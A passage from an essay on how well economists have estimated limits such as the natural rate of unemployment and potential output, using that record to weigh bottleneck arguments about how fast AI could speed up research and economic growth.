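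Greenspan was relying on a hunch, and it could have gone badly. In the 1960s and 1970s, officials had made the opposite mistake of trusting estimates of the natural rate that were too low.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the estimates were too high again. Federal Reserve policymakers regularly publish the unemployment rate they expect in the longer run, once temporary shocks have passed. This rate is the closest official equivalent to the NAIRU, though not exactly the same. The table compares actual unemployment with the midpoint of their main range of projections, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes as *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate*.

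| Year | Longer-run projection made that December | Average unemployment that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 2014 | 5.35% | 6.2% |
| 2016 | 4.85% | 4.9% |
| 2017 | 4.55% | 4.4% |
| 2018 | 4.35% | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 4.1% | 3.7% |

Someone who trusted the 2012 figure would have expected inflation to start climbing in 2015, when unemployment fell below 5.6%. In 2019 inflation was still about 1.5%, under the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Policymakers lowered their estimate by 1.5 points in seven years, mostly after unemployment had fallen further without the inflation they expected. In 2018, when unemployment was 3.9% and inflation was near 2%, Powell explained that many analysts had expected inflation to pick up. When it "moved sideways" instead, they inferred that the natural rate must be lower than they had thought. By Powell's figures, each percentage point off the natural rate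 meant that about 1.6 million more people could be employed without pushing up inflation.

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates for part of this period, and Powell thought that helped keep inflation in check. But higher rates reduce inflation largely by slowing spending and hiring. Unemployment kept falling throughout, so the rate increases can explain only part of the miss.

The floor may have fallen, as Friedman had said it could, because the workforce was older and better educated than in the 1980s and unions were weaker. Or it may have been lower all along. We cannot tell which from the data, and the difference matters little to a forecaster. The Congressional Research Service's *A Changing Natural Rate of Unemployment* notes that economists have not managed to predict when the natural rate would change, which leaves the theory open to the criticism that its failures are explained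 away afterwards. The criticism is fair, because if economists lower the estimate each time inflation fails to appear, no observation can contradict the theory and the estimate cannot serve as a warning.

The NAIRU also became harder to estimate just when policymakers most wanted an estimate. Friedman's account of ever-rising inflation depends on people expecting more inflation once they have experienced some. By the 2010s, most Americans expected inflation to return to about 2% whatever it had been the year before, and inflation responded much less to unemployment. Because the line relating the two was flatter, any error in estimating the line produced a larger error in the NAIRU.

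### Did the inflation of 2021 and 2022 bring the floor back?

Defenders of the NAIRU can point to June 2022, when US consumer price inflation reached 9.1%, the highest in four decades, with unemployment at 3.6%. The longer-run unemployment projection that month was 3.85%, its lowest since the series began in 2009. It looks as though policymakers stopped believing in a limit that the economy then reached.

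The timing does not fit that account very well. By April 2021 inflation had already jumped to 4.2%, while unemployment was still 6.1%, about two points above the estimated floor. Unemployment fell below 4% only at the end of that year, when inflation was about 7%. Anyone relying on the gap between unemployment and the NAIRU would have expected inflation to fall for most of 2021.

The economist and former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers deserves credit for warning in early 2021, when most forecasters disagreed, that the government was spending enough to set off serious inflation. But his prediction in June 2022, which relied more directly on the NAIRU, was much less accurate. He said that containing inflation would take five years of unemployment at 6%, two years at 7.5%, or one year at 10%.

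These options are equivalent only if the floor is at 5%. Each then means five "point-years" of unemployment above it: one point for five years, two and a half for two years, or five for one. With a slope of 0.44, five point-years would lower inflation by 2.2 points. The claim therefore depended on two estimates, the floor and the slope of the line, and on the assumption that the line was straight.

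None of the three happened. Consumer price inflation fell to 3.0% by June 2023, when unemployment was 3.6%, the same as a year earlier. Cheaper energy accounts for much of the drop, but inflation excluding food and energy also fell by more than two points between its 2022 peak and the end of 2023. Unemployment stayed below 4% the whole time, so on the straight line, with a floor at 5%, inflation should have risen.

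One of two serious defences of the underlying theory draws on a 2023 study by Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard. They attributed most of the initial surge in inflation to shocks in the markets for energy, food, and goods in short supply after the pandemic. They found that the tight labour market contributed little at first, though its effect grew and was likely to last longer. Shocks of this kind fade without job losses, which would explain the painless fall in inflation. This defence is convincing, but it implies that unemployment had only a minor influence on inflation in these years, so the theory can be true without the NAIRU being much use to a forecaster.

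Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson, also in 2023, argued instead that the line is curved. They measured the labour market by job vacancies per unemployed person. Inflation hardly responds to a change in this ratio when there are fewer vacancies than unemployed people, but it rises steeply when there are more, because employers compete for workers. The ratio was about 1.2 in 2019 and reached 2 in early 2022, although unemployment was about the same. On the steep part of the curve, a fall in vacancies could also bring inflation down quickly with little extra unemployment. Vacancies did fall in 2022 and 2023, and unemployment barely moved. Andrew Figura and Christopher Waller of the Federal Reserve had argued in July 2022 that vacancies could come down in this way, so the defence is not purely hindsight.

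If Benigno and Eggertsson are right, this history gives less support to people who dismiss estimated limits. On their account, an economy can approach a steep limit for years with no sign of it, because inflation barely responds until employers run short of workers. The data from before 2021 included few months beyond that point, so a straight line fitted to them would miss the bend. The 2010s would then show that the estimated floor was too high, but not that the economy could have gone on tightening indefinitely.

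Inflation did not go away completely. In August 2026 it was running at around 3.6% on the measure the Federal Reserve targets, and it had been above target for more than five years, according to Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor as chairman (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Unemployment was about 4.1%, almost exactly policymakers' June longer-run projection of 4.15%, so the official estimate gives no reason to blame an overheated labour market, though Summers might reasonably say that the job of reducing inflation was never finished. Inflation is supposed to be steady at the NAIRU, and it can be steady at 3.6% as well as at 2%. Part of the recent inflation came from energy. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that tensions abroad had raised energy prices, while longer-term inflation expectations stayed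 close to 2%.

### The number failed, but there is still a limit

Estimates of the NAIRU near 5.7% in the mid-1990s and 5.6% in 2012 implied that unemployment of 4% would bring steadily rising inflation, but in both decades it did not. The confidence placed in these estimates was even harder to justify than the estimates themselves, because evidence of a wide margin of error was available from 1997. Policymakers who took that margin seriously would have had little reason to treat 5% unemployment as a warning of rising inflation.

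None of this shows that unemployment can fall to any level without consequences, and Staiger and colleagues rejected that reading of their results. They could not locate the floor, but they could measure fairly well how much inflation rises when unemployment falls. In one of their equations, cutting unemployment from 5.5% to 4.5% raised inflation by 0.9 percentage points in the first year and by 1.5 points after two. The NAIRU had also moved only modestly over three decades, from 4.9% in 1966 to 7.0% in 1978 and then partly back. No American government has shown that it can hold unemployment at 1% with stable prices, and the inflation of the 1970s is still good evidence against trying.

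Between 2012 and 2019 the official estimate of the NAIRU fell by about a quarter. An error of that size matters a lot to a central bank setting interest rates, but it would make little difference to many arguments about AI takeoff. If someone claims that AI can at most double the pace of research, and the economy's record suggests that the true limit could be closer to triple, progress would still be far from explosive.

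The comparison fails for arguments that depend on a high elasticity of substitution (σ), because a small error in σ then changes the ceiling enormously. An estimate of σ as accurate as the NAIRU estimates were could support a fairly firm conclusion if it is around 0.5, but almost none if it is 0.7 or more.

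## Potential output and its revisions

The NAIRU is an estimated limit on one input, labour. Potential output is the equivalent for a whole economy, the amount it can produce without pushing up inflation. The economist Arthur Okun gave the term roughly this meaning in 1962. As Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate explain in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output* (2018), he did not mean the most an economy could physically make. Output can exceed potential for a while, for example when factories run extra shifts.

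Economists call the percentage difference between actual and potential output the output gap:

output gap = (actual output − potential output) / potential output

A negative output gap means that workers and machines are idle, so a central bank can cut interest rates without much risk of inflation. A positive gap is a reason to raise them. Statisticians measure actual output, but nobody can observe potential output, so any error in estimating it becomes an error in the gap. Suppose output is 98 and economists put potential at 100, so they see a gap of −2% and recommend stimulus. If potential is really 97, their estimate was only 3% too high, but output is already 1% above potential and the advice is wrong.

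### How economists estimate it

The simplest methods are statistical filters, which draw a smooth line through past output and call the line potential. The best-known, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, chooses the trend τ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ(y − τ)² + λ × Σ(change in the slope of τ)²

Here y is the logarithm of output. The first term keeps the trend close to the data, and the second limits how much it bends. When λ is zero, the trend follows every movement in output, and when λ is very large, it becomes a straight line. The formula uses no data on workers, machines or inflation.

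Filters give their least certain estimates at the end of the data, and these latest estimates are the ones policymakers need. Suppose output falls by 3% in a year. If it recovers soon, the estimated trend stays above the dip, and the fall counts mostly as an output gap. If it never recovers, the trend bends down, and the fall counts mostly as lost potential. During that year, nobody has the later data that would separate the two cases.

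The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, builds its estimate from the inputs to production instead. CBO (2025) lists three main ones: the potential labour force, the services that the capital stock provides, and potential total factor productivity, which is the part of output that labour and capital do not account for. With weights close to each input's share of national income, the growth of potential output is roughly

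0.7 × growth of labour + 0.3 × growth of capital services + growth of total factor productivity

If labour grows by 0.5% a year, capital services by 2.5% and productivity by 1.1%, potential output grows by 2.2%.

This method looks more like a measurement of capacity than a filter does, and CBO (2001) judged it better than the alternatives despite its drawbacks. But its inputs are largely trends too. According to Coibion and colleagues, CBO estimates each input's trend growth over the current and previous business cycles and extends it into the future. To remove the effects of booms and recessions, CBO uses the difference between unemployment and its estimated natural rate, so an error in that estimate causes an error in potential output. Economists also calculate total factor productivity as a remainder, so it includes any errors in measuring everything else.

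### How far the estimates moved

Economists keep records of the output data as they stood at each date, before later corrections. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, used these records to calculate the output gap that eight standard methods would have given in each quarter from 1966 to 1997. They then compared each real-time estimate with the one the same method gave for that quarter from the data available in early 2000. The table gives their results for five of the methods, with gaps and revisions as percentages of output.

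| Method | Typical gap, in hindsight | Typical revision | Quarters in which the real-time gap had the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 22% |
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 1.7 | 1.8 | 41% |
| Curved trend | 2.7 | 2.9 | 35% |
| Kuttner's model, which also uses inflation | 3.6 | 4.0 | 49% |
| Straight line | 3.9 | 5.1 | 49% |

For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. With two of them, estimates of whether output was above or below potential were right about half the time. The errors also lasted for years, because a large revision in one quarter was usually followed by a revision of the same sign in the next.

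Corrections to the output figures caused only a small part of the revisions. When Orphanides and van Norden gave the Hodrick–Prescott filter the corrected data but still withheld the later quarters, the typical revision fell only from 1.8 to 1.6. Most of the revision came from not having those later quarters. Adding inflation data to the models made the estimates no more reliable. In theory it should help, since rising inflation is a sign that output is above potential, but the larger models had more parameters to estimate, which offset the benefit.

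These exercises were mechanical, while official forecasters also use judgement. But the Federal Reserve staff's estimates of the output gap for the 1980s and early 1990s were typically revised by 2.8 points, when the gap itself was typically 2.4. The estimates seemed to become more reliable after the mid-1990s, but *The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds that most of this improvement disappears once revisions made after the 2008 financial crisis are included, and that the revisions are still as large as the gap. These figures probably understate the errors, because the estimates made in hindsight can be wrong too.

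### The 1970s, when the limit was lower than officials thought

The NAIRU estimates of the 1990s and 2010s made the economy's limits look tighter than they were. In the 1970s, estimates of potential output were too high, so they understated those limits.

American productivity growth slowed in about 1973, but a trend fitted to the fast growth of earlier decades kept rising at the old rate. If potential output growth falls from 4% to 3% a year and forecasters do not notice, after five years their estimate of potential output will be about 5% too high, and an economy already producing at its potential will appear to have about 5% to spare.

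At the bottom of the 1975 recession, the straight-line method in Orphanides and van Norden's study put output about 10% below potential. With data up to 2000, the same method put the 1975 gap at roughly zero. This case is extreme, partly because one straight line fits decades of changing growth badly, but seven of the eight methods overstated spare capacity on average between 1966 and 1997. The official estimates of the 1960s and 1970s, from the President's Council of Economic Advisers, needed even larger revisions than the Federal Reserve's later ones.

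Athanasios Orphanides, who worked at the Federal Reserve, argued in a series of papers that this mistake was one of the main reasons the central bank let inflation rise so far. Officials thought the economy had plenty of room to grow, so they kept interest rates too low. Economists still disagree about how much of the inflation this explains, since oil prices and political pressure on the Federal Reserve also played a part, but they disagree much less about whether officials overestimated that room.

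Estimates of potential output proved too low in the 1990s but too high in the 1970s, so the 1990s alone don't show that estimated limits are generally too strict. An estimate that research compute hardly limits AI progress could be wrong in the same way as those of the 1970s, with the true ceiling well below the estimated one.

### CBO's projection for 2017

In the late 1990s, American productivity grew faster than CBO had expected, and CBO repeatedly raised its projections of potential output. By 2001 it had concluded that information technology explained much of the acceleration, and it built that into its forecasts, but the boom did not last. In 2005 CBO estimated that the potential output of nonfarm businesses would grow by 3.43% a year between 2000 and 2015, according to CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP*. By 2015 it had cut its estimate for the same period to 2.45%.

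CBO also lowered its projection of potential output for 2017. By February 2014, it had cut the figure by 7.3% from its January 2007 projection, made before the financial crisis, according to a CBO report quoted in beSpacific's *Revisions to CBO's Projection of Potential Output Since 2007*. Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report* describes a later update that brought the total reduction to about 9%.

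The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) compares CBO's 2008 and 2017 estimates of potential output for the third quarter of 2016, and the newer estimate is 10.4% lower. Actual output that quarter was 11% below potential by the 2008 estimate, which would mean a deep slump, but 1% below by the 2017 estimate, which is close to normal. Estimated potential growth for the three years to early 2016 also fell between the two editions, from 2.5% a year to 1.6%.

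CBO attributed about half of the 9% reduction to trends that had begun before the recession, but it made that judgement in hindsight. In *What Do Changing Estimates of Potential Output Tell Us?*, J. W. Mason examined CBO's successive forecasts for 2015. Output ended up about 12% below its long-run trend, and CBO's last forecast before the recession had included only about a quarter of that shortfall.

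CBO's latest long-range projection, from February 2026, has potential output growing by 2.1% a year until 2030 and by 1.8% a year from 2031 to 2036 (*The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides*, 2026). The forecast includes faster productivity growth as more businesses adopt generative AI (CBO, 2026). AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts this boost at 0.1 percentage points. If it applies every year, output will be about 1% higher after a decade than without AI.

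That is the bottom of the range of published forecasts. It does fit the data so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, finds that AI's effect on national productivity still appears small. But CBO's figure is an assumption used to make the projection, so citing the projected 1.8% as evidence that the economy cannot grow much faster with AI just repeats the assumption. CBO also based the forecast on economic developments up to early December 2025, so it does not account for new AI capabilities in 2026.

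### Why the estimates follow recent output

If potential output is a limit on what an economy can sustain, a temporary fall in spending should leave estimates of it almost unchanged. Coibion and colleagues tested this using events that other economists had already identified, such as unexpected changes in interest rates and government spending. They tracked how output and the Federal Reserve staff's estimates of potential output changed after each event.

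Estimates of potential output respond too much to temporary events and too slowly to lasting ones. An unexpected rise in interest rates lowers output only for a time, but the estimate of potential, after hardly moving at first, gradually falls and stays down. An improvement in productivity raises capacity permanently, but the estimate takes about two years to catch up.

CBO's estimates behaved much the same way, including its forecasts of potential growth five years ahead, which a temporary shock should not affect. So did the OECD's and the International Monetary Fund's estimates for dozens of countries. A Hodrick–Prescott filter applied to the output data of the time responded to almost every event just as the American estimates did. The official estimates draw on labour-force data, capital stocks and expert judgement, but they appear to contain little more information than a smoothed version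 of recent output.

A simple average is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose an economy grows by 3% a year for three years and then by 1% a year for two, because people are spending less. Its five-year average growth drops from 3% to 2.2%, even though no factories have closed and workers have kept their skills. If forecasters use that average as their estimate of how fast the economy *can* grow, they will conclude that it is performing close to its limit. If the slump continues, the average will keep falling towards 1%, and the slow growth will look increasingly normal.

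Coibion and colleagues give an example from the Great Depression. A Hodrick–Prescott filter would have shown the output gap closing sometime between 1934 and 1936, even though mass unemployment continued. Output then grew rapidly, which would have been hard if the economy had already reached its limit.

Valerie Ramey (2018), an economist who discussed the paper at its presentation, called this part convincing. Some individual results are weaker. In the American data since 1987, the effect of interest-rate surprises on output itself is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. After a cut in oil supply, estimates of potential seemed to rise while output fell, but this result disappeared when the team used a different statistical method. The main pattern is more secure because it appears for several kinds of event and in data from several institutions.

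The fall in estimates of potential output during the slow recovery after 2009 is poor evidence that the economy had run into a limit, because the estimates would have fallen after several years of weak growth whatever the cause. This casts doubt on a common explanation for the slow recovery, in which CBO attributed about two-thirds of the weakness to slower growth in potential output.

Coibion and colleagues tried another method, which Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah developed in 1989. It uses output and unemployment to separate shocks that affect output permanently from those that fade, and counts only the permanent ones as changes in potential. By this method, the gap between potential and actual output widened by about 5 percentage points from early 2007 to early 2017, while the official estimate of the gap in early 2017 was close to zero. Related methods gave 5 to 10 points. Unemployment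 kept falling until 2019 while inflation stayed below target, so the economy did have some spare capacity in 2017, but two years of moderate growth could not show whether it had as much as 5%.

Estimates of how fast AI research can go have the same weakness when they are based on its recent speed. The data only cover what laboratories achieved with the mix of researchers and chips they had. If progress speeds up and a forecaster raises the estimated cap to match, the new cap fits the data better, but the forecaster has learned little about the actual limit.

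### Hysteresis

A slump may also reduce potential output itself. Economists call this hysteresis, a term from physics for when a system's state depends on its history. If hysteresis is strong, how much an economy can produce depends partly on how high governments and central banks have kept demand.

Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers made the idea prominent in 1986, as an explanation for unemployment in Europe. Unemployment there had risen sharply in the 1970s and early 1980s and then stayed high, without the continuing fall in inflation that a fixed NAIRU would imply. In one of their explanations, unions bargain mainly for people who have jobs. When a recession throws some members out of work, the remaining members ask for the highest wage that lets them keep their own jobs, which is too high for employers to take the others back. Unemployment then stays at its new level after the original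 shock has passed. Long spells without work can have a similar effect if people lose skills or stop looking for jobs.

A slump can also reduce later output by lowering investment, which leaves businesses with fewer machines. Businesses may also cut research that would have raised productivity. CBO estimated that the 2008 recession would reduce potential output by about 2% on average between 2017 and 2021 through its effects on capital, hours worked and productivity.

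Much of the apparent evidence for hysteresis after 2008 comes from estimates of potential output. Laurence Ball showed in 2014 that in most advanced economies, the estimates had fallen by nearly as much as output. Antonio Fatás and Summers later found that cuts in government budgets lowered output first and estimates of potential afterwards. Hysteresis would produce both patterns, but they would also appear without it if the estimates follow output after any long slump, as Coibion and colleagues found.

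Better evidence would come from measuring output many years after a shock that clearly affected only spending. Coibion and colleagues report that most studies of interest-rate and government-spending shocks are consistent with no permanent effect, and Blanchard, in a 2017 review, also emphasised how little evidence there was. These findings don't rule out hysteresis, because the effects of a single policy surprise are small and hard to follow for a decade, and a deep slump may do lasting damage that a mild one doesn't. However, research on large recessions in several countries has found that output eventually caught up with the level projected before the recession, which suggests that output can recover even from severe damage.

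If limits respond to pressure, data from periods of low pressure are a poor guide to them. An AI laboratory with plenty of chips has little reason to find out how few it could manage with, so its past use may overstate how many it needs. However, the case for hysteresis in national economies is too weak to show that AI research works this way. A laboratory under pressure could also skip work that matters later.

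## Limits that held, and how to count the record fairly

Estimates of the NAIRU and potential output changed a good deal, but output per person in the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate of about 2% a year since 1870, through electrification, the car, antibiotics, computers and the internet. That stability is the best evidence that something can hold back even very powerful technologies.

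### 150 years of steady growth

In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones plots the series using historical estimates up to 1928 and official national accounts after that. On a logarithmic scale, where constant growth makes a straight line, the data fit very well to a line rising by 2% a year, a rate at which incomes double every 35 years. Incomes departed from the line for some years around the Great Depression and the Second World War, but then returned to it.

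Anyone who expected new technology to speed up economic growth would have been wrong several times. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, describes the case an economist could have made for faster growth in the late 1960s. World population growth was near its peak, more people were going to university, and engineers were using computers to design better computers. A forecast that growth would double might have sounded reasonable, but American growth slumped after 1970. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist (2026), points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Income per person has less than tripled since then.

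Jones does not conclude that anything caps growth at 2%. He divides the 2 percentage points of annual growth since the 1950s by source:

- 0.7 points from devoting a rising share of resources to research
- 0.5 from rising education
- 0.3 from letting talented people into jobs that had been closed to them
- 0.2 from a larger share of people working
- 0.3 from population growth, which supplies more researchers

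Of these sources of growth, only population growth can continue indefinitely, and it is slowing. On this account, the steady 2% is a sum of mostly temporary boosts. In chipmaking, for example, doubling the density of a chip took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the 1970s. Jones suggests that a major invention every few decades may have kept growth from falling, and that AI could simply be the next one, though he also thinks AI could raise growth.

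The straight line has two possible explanations. Either the slow parts of the economy hold back the fast ones, or ideas keep getting harder to find and each great invention only makes up for that. Both are reasons not to infer an acceleration from one impressive technology. They differ in what they imply for AI, because a large enough increase in researchers could make up for harder ideas for a while but would help much less if an input were missing.

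The line is also less steady than it looks on a 150-year chart. American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). The chart also starts in 1870, so it leaves out the far slower growth before the Industrial Revolution. The long-run rate has therefore risen at least once.

### Baumol's cost disease

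In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained how an economy can grow slowly even when one part of it progresses rapidly. His standard example was a string quartet. Playing a Beethoven quartet takes as many musicians and as much time now as it did when he wrote it, while factory workers produce many times more. Musicians would leave for other work if their pay didn't rise roughly in line with factory pay, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

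Suppose 100 people live on equal amounts of goods and care. At first, 50 people make 50 units of goods and the other 50 provide 50 units of care. Then machines make goods workers ten times as productive. If people still want equal amounts of both, about 9 workers make the goods, 91 provide care, and everyone has about 1.8 times as much as before. Another tenfold improvement in making goods raises that only to 1.98 times. Further progress in goods can't raise it past 2 times, because 100 people can provide at most 100 units of care. Jones (2025) describes this as growth held back by what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

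The size of the effect depends on whether people keep spending on the slow sector. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, checked this with 89 categories of American consumer spending between 1929 and 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending over time, as Baumol's theory predicts, but Nordhaus estimated that this slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The slowdown would get worse if AI greatly widened the gap between the fast and slow sectors.

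### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) turns Baumol's idea into a model of the whole economy. It divides production into tasks. Within each task, machines can fully replace people once they are cheap enough. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and the paper sets the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) at 0.3. The tasks with the lowest output are the "weak links" that limit everything else.

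The model gives a simple formula for an extreme case. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the CES ceiling again, with 1 − s as the share of the input that stays fixed.

| σ between tasks | Gain in GDP from infinite software (2% of GDP) | Gain in GDP from infinite cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
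|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

With σ at 0.3, perfect automation of all the thinking work in the economy would raise GDP by a little under a fifth. As evidence for a low σ, Jones and Tonetti note that the share of business income going to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. When two inputs are hard to substitute for each other, the one that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income.

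To see what this implies over time, they first look at automation since 1950. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, so most of the gain came from moving more tasks over to machines. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

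These results depend on the share of tasks businesses had automated in each decade, for which no official data exist. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". The resulting estimates are 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, the 3.6-point gap falls to 0.1.

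They then project growth in two cases where automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. In the first, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

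Those figures are from March 2026, and the paper is marked preliminary. By July, the fast case had 13% growth in 2040, with σ lowered to 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). So one of the most careful bottleneck arguments includes a case in which growth exceeds six times its historical rate within fourteen years.

Whether growth eventually explodes in the model depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Above 1, growth explodes. Roughly,

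Φ = (people's own improvement at their tasks + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial growth of the economy

For American business, Φ is (0.5% + 1.43 × 1.7%) / 3%, or just under 1. For the computer industry, with an automation rate of 4%, it is about 2. If the automation rate for American business were 2.0% instead of 1.7%, Φ would be 1.1 and growth would explode there too. The rate comes from ChatGPT's estimates, which are surely not accurate to 0.3 percentage points. The conclusion that an explosion would be slow is more reliable, because even with Φ at 2 it takes about 40 years.

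One objection is that people can aim research at the bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task in a fixed pattern, so the hardest tasks stay the hardest. But companies would have a very strong incentive to work on whatever was slowing everything else down, as Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Coey adds that AI may also change numbers that are fixed in the model, such as how much a given research effort yields.

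This is a good objection, but the incentive is not new. Hospitals and schools have been expensive for decades, and anyone who found a way to halve their costs would have become very rich. The data behind the model already reflect whatever success people had in aiming research at these bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, so the objection needs a reason to expect aimed research to work better now. One such reason would be AI that can do tasks no earlier machine could attempt, but this has to be shown for each task.

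Bayesian Investor accepts most of the weak-links model but disputes the dates, predicting that robots will match typical human workers at general labour by around 2030, that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, and that the remaining weak links will be things like energy rather than human labour. The disagreement is mainly about when machines will be able to do the last tasks. The model cannot settle this because it takes the difficulty of those tasks as given. In the model's slower case, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not some tasks always require humans.

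### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such an acceleration had begun. He defined a singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year. In his model this can happen if information capital, meaning computers and software, can replace labour with σ above 1. In one simulation, with σ at 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Nordhaus worked out what the economy should look like as it approaches a singularity and compared that with American data up to about 2015.

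| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Is σ between capital and labour above 1? | Ambiguous, because estimates are close to 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, but slowly |
| Is the capital stock growing ever faster relative to output? | No, the ratio has drifted down |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes, but slowly |
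| Do measurement errors hide an acceleration? | No sign of it in industries that use computers |

Two of the six tests were weakly positive. Nordhaus extended those two trends and found they would take roughly a century to reach the levels that go with 20% growth. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

The conclusion has held up for a decade, but the tests are much better at showing that an acceleration had not begun than at predicting when one will. In its early years, an accelerating process looks like a slow trend, and extending that trend in a straight line will always put the result far in the future. An acceleration of AI research would also show up inside a few companies well before it reached national income statistics.

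Nordhaus himself gives a reason the past may mislead. If an airline goes from two pilots per plane to one, output per pilot doubles. If it goes from one to none, the supply of pilots stops limiting the number of flights. Earlier inventions were like the first change, because people still had to do part of the work. This fits the weak-links model, in which the largest gains come only when machines take over the last tasks.

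### Building a fair record

Limits that failed are more memorable than limits that held. Suppose experts forecast 100 limits and 30 of them fail. If writers retell 20 of the failures and only 10 of the 70 successes, a reader will see 30 cases, two-thirds of them failures, even though only 30% of the forecasts failed. The bias also works against forecasts of acceleration, since people enjoy retelling failed predictions of free energy and robot servants.

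A fairer method is to choose forecasts by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as taking every long-range projection that one agency published, and to write down exactly what each forecast claimed, and when, before looking up the result. The record should include the kind of premise each forecast relied on, because an estimate can fail in ways that a physical bound cannot. It should also include the direction and size of any error and how long it took to become clear. A forecast limit was too strict if reality went past it, and too loose if the true limit was tighter.

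In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert, who worked for Shell, forecast that American oil output would peak between 1965 and about 1970. Part of his argument was true by definition, since people cannot pump more oil than can be recovered. The date of the peak depended on estimates of how much could be recovered, either 150 or 200 billion barrels. Output did peak in 1970, and by 2008 it had fallen by almost half. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale at a reasonable cost. Output passed the 1970 peak in 2018 and later exceeded 13 million barrels a day. Hubbert's forecast looked very successful in 2005, but by 2020 output was far above what he had predicted.

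In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected a growing population to make resources scarce, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would cost more in 1990, after inflation. All five became cheaper, their combined price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576. When Katherine Kiel and two colleagues reran the bet in 2010 for other ten-year periods since 1900, they found that Ehrlich would have won most of them, yet people still cite his loss as proof that resource limits are imaginary.

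To count steady growth fairly, we need a forecast that someone made in advance. Nordhaus quotes one from 1965 by Herbert Simon (no relation to Julian), an AI pioneer who won the Nobel prize in economics. Simon thought computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but expected a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity".

| Forecast | Kind of premise | Direction of error | Size of error | Time until it was clear |
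|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRU of about 5.7% (mid-1990s) | Estimate | Too strict | 1.7 points, against unemployment in 2000 | About 4 years |
| Potential output in 1975 | Estimate | Too loose | About 10% of output, by the worst method | Many years |
| CBO's 2007 projection of potential output in 2017 | Estimate | Too loose, by CBO's later figures | About 9% | 7 years or more |
| Hubbert's curve for US oil (1956) | Identity plus an estimate | Right about the peak, then too strict | Output over a third above the 1970 peak, instead of far below it | About 60 years |
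| Ehrlich's side of the metals bet (1980) | Estimate | Too strict | Prices fell by more than half instead of rising | 10 years |
| No great acceleration from computers (1965) | Estimate | None so far | None so far | Still holding after 60 years |

The errors in the table go both ways, so they are a reason to use wider intervals, but not to assume that limits usually turn out looser than experts say. If someone estimates that AI can at most triple the pace of research, the forecast should give meaningful probability to a true limit of two and to one well above three. The range should be even wider when the estimate depends on current technology, as Hubbert's did.

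The table can't provide a failure rate to apply to AI. Its six cases were chosen because they are well known, and a fair record has to avoid that bias. Three of them come from the same economy and use related methods, so they are not independent. Four or five of the six failed, depending on whether Hubbert's forecast counts as a failure.

### How AI research differs from a national economy

A bottleneck argument about compute starts from a much better measured input than any argument about the NAIRU. An AI lab can count its chips and knows how each one was used, whereas nobody can observe the NAIRU or potential output, even afterwards. But the limit that compute places on progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily other inputs can replace compute, and we can't observe that in AI research any more than we can in the economy.

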